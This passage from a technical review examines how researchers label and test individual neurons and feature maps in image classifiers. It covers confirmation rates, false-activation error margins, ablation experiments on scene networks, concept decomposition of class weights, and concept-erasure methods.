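Confirming a label means little if the neuron is active on most pictures. The "central reservation" neuron responds to 85% of pictures for other labels, so a typical wrong label would also pass the 80% requirement. In the same study, the labels "highways", from CLIP-Dissect (a labelling method based on an image-and-text model), and "outdoor urban scene", from the language model GPT-4, also passed for this neuron.

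The significance test doesn't solve this problem. The "fence" neuron passes it with p = 0.0006 because it usually responds more strongly to fences (median 3.07) than to other pictures (median 1.61), but its activation is still weak evidence that a picture contains a fence. Some of the apparent false activations may be correct, since a picture that Google returns for "field" or "city" could contain a fence.

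The confirmation rate and the Mann-Whitney test both favour labels that are too narrow. The confirmation rate is precision as Oikarinen and colleagues define it, and the Mann-Whitney test is based on the same comparison as inverse AUC. Precision and inverse AUC both fail the missing-labels test. For example, GPT-4 labelled the ADE20K "crosswalk" neuron "street scene", and that label did just as well. The neuron activated for 92.1% of street-scene pictures and 29.9% of others. If it responds to streets in general, pictures of crosswalks will activate it too, even though "crosswalk" is too narrow a label.

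Six of the 32 confirmed SUN2012 neurons have the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scene classes. These neurons feed directly into the output, so several may help to indicate the scene class without separately representing mountains as objects. The shared label suggests redundancy, but the neurons aren't exact copies, since the share of other pictures that activate them ranges from 41% to 68%.

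Two later studies of concept induction check their labels on held-out data. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, test the labels on new recordings and count only responses of at least 60% of the maximum. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) reserves 30% of its images for validation.

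### Error margins

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured how often pictures without a concept activate the neuron labelled with that concept, using four cut-offs. For "central reservation", the rate falls from 85.0% for any response above zero to 58.0% above 20% of the maximum, 19.7% above 40% and 2.9% above 60%. So a strong response is much more informative than a weak one. The tables don't give the same rates for pictures with a central reservation, so the 60% cut-off might also miss most of those.

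Requiring several neurons to be active at once also helps. The rates for "skyscraper", counting any response above zero, are:

| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

This is direct evidence that a group of neurons can indicate an object more reliably than a single neuron. If the four neurons' false activations were independent, the last rate would be about 7%. It is actually 13.1%, so the same pictures tend to falsely activate several of them.

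Dalal and colleagues call these false-activation rates error margins. For example, 12.4% of pictures without a buffet activate the "buffet" neuron above 20% of its maximum, and they infer that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. This confuses two probabilities. If a share $\pi$ of all pictures contains the concept, and the neuron is active on a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, the chance that an active neuron is right is

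$$P(\text{concept}\mid\text{active})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

If 1% of photographs show a buffet and all of those activate the neuron, then out of 1,000 photographs it would correctly detect a buffet in 10 and wrongly detect one in about 123 others. That means 92% of its detections would be wrong. If 10% of photographs contain a fence, only 12% of those that activate the SUN2012 "fence" neuron would contain one, so seeing the neuron active would barely change an observer's estimate of whether a fence is present.

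The researchers also tested whether the false-activation rates measured on web pictures hold for ADE20K. Paid annotators added missing concept labels to 1,050 of its photographs, so fewer objects were left unlabelled. For "central reservation", counting any response above zero, the rate was 44.9% on these photographs, compared with 85.0% on the web pictures. But for "crosswalk" at the 40% cut-off, it was 9.8% instead of 1.5%, so a user who relied on the web estimate would expect far too few false activations.

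Of 33 concepts and groups of neurons, 13 had significantly lower rates on ADE20K at the loosest cut-off and 23 at the strictest. Dalal and colleagues then ran a combined test on only these significant cases and again found lower rates on ADE20K. The combined test adds almost no evidence, because it included only cases that already showed the difference.

### Which checks the feature-map scores have had

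Testing on new images guards against labels or sets of maps that fit only the photographs used to choose them. Counting images without the concept guards against maps that respond to too much. The main methods differ in which of these safeguards they have:

| Method | Tested on new images? | Counts images without the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection's labels for single maps | only in special cases, such as the airplane map | yes |
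| Mu and Andreas's logical formulas | no | yes |
| Greedy search for a set of maps | no | no |
| *Net2Vec*, segmentation | yes | no |
| *Net2Vec*, classification | yes | yes |
| Linear segmentation on ADE20K | yes | yes |
| Concept induction on dense layers | yes | yes |

Linear segmentation is the only method here that outlines objects and has both safeguards, but it doesn't show which features an object needs.

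Human raters have also checked Network Dissection's labels, but they saw only the images that activated each map most strongly. In Oikarinen and colleagues' terms, this measures recall, so raters could have accepted "furniture" for a map that responds only to beds.

The greedy search would benefit most from further checks, and an error-margin test would be easy to add. Xie and colleagues' 800 photographs include 50 of streets, where beds should be very rare. Counting how often the maps chosen for beds are active in the street photographs at several cut-offs would give a first estimate of their false-activation rate.

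## Removing feature maps to test whether the network uses them

A feature map's activations can correlate closely with the presence of beds without affecting whether the network classifies a scene as a bedroom. Researchers test for an effect by removing, or ablating, the map. They usually set every value of the chosen maps to zero, run the rest of the network as before, and compare the accuracy for each scene class with the original. In scene networks, removing a handful of maps can sharply reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy.

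### Removing the "bed" map

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed feature maps one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18 networks trained on Places365 or ImageNet. Without retraining the networks, they then measured accuracy on validation photographs, using 200 per class for Places.

Map 115 in conv5 of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a map that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the conv5 maps, removing the map lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

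That last figure is for the worst-hit of 365 classes, which would lose accuracy even if the changes were random. Suppose that removing a map flips 10 of the network's 200 answers for a class, each at random from right to wrong or wrong to right. The typical net change would be about 3 photographs, or 1.6 percentage points, and the worst of the 365 classes would lose about 5 points. Chance therefore inflates the figure but probably doesn't explain it. The classes that lost accuracy also fit what the maps respond to.

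The researchers then removed several maps one after another, each time choosing the map whose removal most lowered accuracy on a particular class. Removing five maps lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random maps had almost no effect. The researchers don't mention choosing the maps on one set of photographs and testing on another, so these figures may somewhat overestimate the effect.

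They also repeated the rotation test with removal, rotating the layer at random, setting one of the rotated axes to zero, and rotating back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing an original map did. So the classifier's reliance on the layer, like the matches with concepts, is aligned with the individual maps.

### Removing all but 20 maps

Bau and colleagues ran the removal in both directions on the 512 maps of conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each scene class, they ranked the maps by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on training photographs, and then measured the effect of removing whole groups on validation photographs. Their score for a single class is balanced accuracy at telling that class from all the others, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for "ski resort":

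| Maps removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

For one class, the four most important maps respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results for other classes are similar. On average, removing a class's 20 most important maps reduced balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

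A score of 77.7% can hide many false positives. A network that recognised 95% of ski resorts but also labelled 40% of all other scenes as ski resorts would score 77.5%. The stripped network's accuracy over all classes is only 2.1%, so it can recognise hardly anything else and may well be answering "ski resort" far too often. The 20 maps contain most of the evidence for a ski resort, but the network may need the other maps to tell when a scene is not one.

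For a second piece of evidence, Bau and colleagues changed the input image instead of setting maps to zero. They altered a ski resort photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the network classified it as a bedroom. The changes weakened the snow, mountain, house and tree maps and strengthened maps for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 such attacks, the maps that changed most were the ones that the removal tests had identified as important to the original class and the false one.

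### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

Each class has the same number of validation photographs, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points for youth hostels lowers it by 23/365, or 0.06 points. Even a class that dropped from 100% to zero would lower it by only 0.27 points. Small gains in other classes can offset some of the loss.

The same arithmetic shows that scenes share maps. Removing the 20 ski resort maps lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, or about 256 points summed over all classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those points, so most of the loss must have come from other scenes. This makes sense if the maps represent things like snow and trees, which many scenes contain.

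The representation of a scene class is therefore distributed over a fairly small group of maps, each of which also helps identify other classes. How the network encodes *objects* is less clear. Without map 115, the network keeps most of its overall accuracy, and its accuracy on bedrooms falls by only 15 points. This could be because other maps also respond to beds, or because pillows and lamps are enough to identify a bedroom. Scene accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. A direct test would be to remove map 115, train a new weighted sum of the remaining maps, and measure how well it still outlines beds.

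Freiesleben had asked for removal experiments but finds these results unconvincing. He puts the average class loss at about 8% and expects that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane maps would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. The small average loss is a fair objection for single maps, but his prediction about the airplane maps is a guess, and the losses of over 40 points from removing ten well-chosen maps count against it.

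### Selective maps and important maps

The 2018 experiments were a reply to *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), which had found that selective units are not especially important. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity with the same formula as CCMAS, applied to the class that activated each unit most strongly, then removed units and recorded the damage to the whole network's performance.

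In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective maps tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

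Zhou and colleagues found the same thing for overall accuracy in the Places AlexNet. For the worst-hit class, the relationship reversed, and removing more selective maps did more damage. Both results can hold because removing a map that the network uses for only one class harms only that class, which barely changes an average over 365 classes. Concept labels also helped to predict the worst-hit class. Using only each map's IoUs with Broden's concepts, a simple classifier identified it correctly for 38.7% of the maps in two networks that it had not been trained on.

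A map can also respond to one object without being highly selective for one class. A map that detected beds perfectly would be active in bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so its class selectivity would be modest. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as objects. Bau and colleagues found that the maps in VGG-16 that were important to many classes matched concepts better than those important to one class or none.

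*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) distinguishes whether a network uses selective maps from whether it needs them. Freiesleben summarises experiments that controlled selectivity during training, in which discouraging it could even improve performance. The 2018 removal study by Zhou and colleagues also suggests that a network can do without much of it. When they trained an AlexNet with a random half of its conv5 maps switched off in each batch, it lost only 2 points of accuracy. It had many fewer interpretable maps, and removing any one conv5 map did far less damage to its worst-hit class. A localised code evidently depends on how the network is trained, and a scene classifier can manage with a much less localised one.

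### What a zero means to the later layers

The standard objection to removal is that it puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, so the errors might come from that state rather than from the missing information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes deletion, which takes information away, from spoofing, which supplies false information. It argues that nearly any change to an internal component has this problem.

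Zero is a normal value for a map that follows a ReLU. A bed map, for example, is at or near zero in most street photographs. But setting it to zero while the pillow and headboard maps are strongly active creates an unusual combination. Later layers may treat this as evidence that there is no bed, which is worse than having no evidence either way.

Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a map with its average did more damage than replacing it with zeros in networks trained on CIFAR-10. An average response everywhere may be even less natural than zeros for a map that is usually either silent or strongly active. A gentler option is to scale the activity down. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), halving the activity of components gave similar estimates of their importance to zeroing them, and those estimates predicted the effects of zeroing. This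 is reassuring about the use of zeros, at least for the networks tested.

Training with dropout would expose the network to zeroed activations, but Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that it also changes the representation the researcher wanted to study.

### Maps that back each other up

Removing maps one at a time can also miss maps that matter. Suppose two bed maps each add 1 to the score for "bedroom", and the score has to exceed 0.5 for the network to give that answer. Removing either map leaves a score of 1, so the answer stays the same, while removing both leaves 0. A researcher who tests one map at a time would conclude that the network doesn't use beds.

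The four maps that Mu and Andreas described as "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)" could be a case like this. Bau and colleagues' ranking and the first step of a sequential search are both vulnerable to the problem because they score each map alone. A low score for a single map is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, but a large loss is still good evidence that the network uses the map, apart from the worry about spoofing.

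Removing all the maps that match a concept would account for such backups. Retraining afterwards would not help, because the network could learn to recognise beds again from the remaining maps. The test would then show whether the network can learn to do without the removed maps, rather than whether it was using them.

### Splitting a scene class into concepts

In a network whose last layer is linear, it is possible to work out what each concept adds to the answer without removing anything. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start from the weights $w_k$ that the network uses to score scene class $k$, one per feature map. They write them as a sum of concept vectors:

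$$w_k=s_1q_1+s_2q_2+\dots+s_nq_n+r$$

Each $q_i$ is a vector trained to detect one Broden object or part, rescaled to length 1. The amounts $s_i$ must be positive, and the residual $r$ is whatever the concepts can't explain. A greedy search adds the concept that shrinks the residual most, then the next, and so on. If $a$ lists each map's average response to a photograph, the class score splits in the same way:

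$$w_k^{\mathsf T}a=s_1q_1^{\mathsf T}a+\dots+s_nq_n^{\mathsf T}a+r^{\mathsf T}a$$

(The full score also includes a constant for each class.)

Take a toy layer with a pillow map, a fabric map and a lamp map, where "bedroom" has the weights (5.8, 0.6, 2). The concept vector for "bed" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the one for "lamp" is (0, 0, 1). The search picks "bed" first, with $s=5$, because this lowers the squared length of the residual from 38 to 13. Adding "lamp" with $s=2$ lowers it to 9, and the residual is then (1.8, −2.4, 0). For a photograph with average responses of (2, 0.5, 1), the score is:

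| Part | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 5 × (0.8×2 + 0.6×0.5) | 9.5 | 68% |
| Lamp | 2 × 1 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Residual | 1.8×2 − 2.4×0.5 | 2.4 | 17% |
| Total | 5.8×2 + 0.6×0.5 + 2×1 | 13.9 | |

The results for real networks are messier. For one photograph of a living room, wall (24.8%), sofa (9.3%) and table (6.25%) contributed most, and the residual was 40.2%. A topiary garden got 21% from "hedge" but also 6.6% from "tail" and 4.5% from "sheep", presumably because people clip hedges into animal shapes. In a ResNet50 trained on Places365, the 660 concepts left an average of 65.9% unexplained. Some of this residual may be evidence against a class, which ends up there because the method allows only positive amounts of each concept.

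The method can show that a network classified a scene correctly by using concepts that seem unrelated to it. In VGG-16, "airplane" contributed to a correct "crosswalk" classification and "sofa" to a correct "market" one. These concept labels need some caution, because concept vectors overlap and the search may pick "airplane" only because it is the closest available match for something Broden has no label for.

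A large contribution also doesn't determine the predicted class by itself, since the living room's wall may add just as much to the "bedroom" score. Decomposing the *difference* between two classes' weights in the same way would show which concepts separate them.

### Intervening on concepts

If a concept is spread across several feature maps, removing those maps also removes whatever else they represent. Newer methods try to erase only the concept. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compare three such methods in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. Their own method sets the erased concept's strength to zero and keeps the strengths of the other listed concepts, while changing the representation as little as possible.

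Suppose a toy layer has two maps, "bed" is the direction (1, 0), "quilt" is the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph produces the responses (3, 1). The strength of "bed" is then 3 and that of "quilt" is 2.6. Setting the first map to zero gives (0, 1), which reduces "bed" to 0 but also reduces "quilt" to 0.8. The method instead returns (0, 3.25), which reduces "bed" to 0 and keeps "quilt" at 2.6.

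Canizales and colleagues then look for the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure changes the network's answer, and the smallest sets that preserve it when everything else is erased. Searching for sets deals with the backup problem, since a pair of concepts can be necessary even when neither is necessary alone. For one group of ship photographs, the answer changed only when they erased both "bay" and "countryside". In most of their cases, ten or fewer sets covered every photograph with the same kind of answer. The concept vectors come from text descriptions and an approximate translation between networks, so the names aren't always believable, as with "fairy" and "coal" in the explanations for satellite images of annual crops.

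Erasure can still push maps to values that real photographs might never produce, as in the toy result (0, 3.25), where the second map rose from 1. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) addresses this by estimating where natural representations lie and restricting each erasing step to that region. Its best version achieved state-of-the-art erasure against nonlinear classifiers across 119 settings, which covered language models and image attributes but not scene maps.

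Other recent experiments still test whether the chosen parts matter more than other parts:

- *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranks channels by how much of their reconstructed image falls on the tail of one Birman cat. Removing the high-ranked channels affected the classification of other Birman photographs more than removing the low-ranked ones. A ranking from one photograph can thus carry over to others.
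- *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports a much larger drop in the class score from removing the ten most influential concepts than from removing ten random ones. Random concepts are an easy baseline to beat.
- *OCCAM* (2026) removes the concept's region from the photograph, using Broden, and measures the fall in the class score. Like Zhou's deletion of objects, this doesn't test particular maps.
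- Sharma suppressed eight sparse-autoencoder directions in the aircraft network, one at a time. None of them changed a single prediction, even when suppressed over the whole image.

Sharma's result contrasts with the 15-point effect of removing the bed map. The aircraft network may spread its evidence over more directions, or the autoencoder may have split each concept so finely that removing any one piece has little effect.

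### An experiment on walls

Removing feature maps could show whether "misleading" concepts cause errors, which Xie and colleagues' negative correlation could not show. If recognising walls leads the network to confuse indoor scenes, removing the maps that represent "wall" should reduce the confusion.

The experiment could use the same 16-class AlexNet. A researcher would use the training photographs to choose one fixed set of conv5 maps for "wall", then confirm on new photographs that a weighted sum of the remaining maps finds walls poorly but still finds beds. If that sum still finds walls well, the set is too small. The researcher would then set the chosen maps to zero and have the network classify the roughly 3,000 test photographs again.

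The outcome to count is how many indoor photographs change from a wrong indoor class to the right one, and how many change the other way. If $b$ photographs improve and $c$ get worse, the evidence for a real difference is approximately

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

With 60 photographs improved and 30 worse, $z$ is 3.2, which chance would rarely produce. With 50 improved and 40 worse, $z$ is 1.1, which chance could easily produce. This comparison counts individual photographs, so it is not limited to 16 data points.

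This test needs several controls. If removing equally active maps that don't respond to walls also helps, the benefit has nothing to do with walls. Removing the bed maps should make bedrooms and offices harder to tell apart. The researcher should also count the indoor photographs that the network now classifies as outdoor scenes, since removing the wall maps could reduce confusion between indoor scenes simply by making rooms look like streets to the network. Repeating the test with the maps' activity halved, or with the layer's activity shifted along an encoding direction for "wall", would show whether the result depends on setting the maps to zero.

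*Inference Dynamics* (2026) suggests the stricter standard of comparing the edited network's answer with its answer to a matched photograph that lacks the cue. This works for objects that someone can remove from the room but is impractical for walls, where the test would have to rely on the controls.

If the confusion stayed the same, walls probably add about equally to every indoor class. If it got worse, the network must be using the wall maps to tell rooms apart, perhaps because those maps also respond to wallpaper, tiles or office partitions. Either result would count against the hypothesis, even if the correlation across classes were real.
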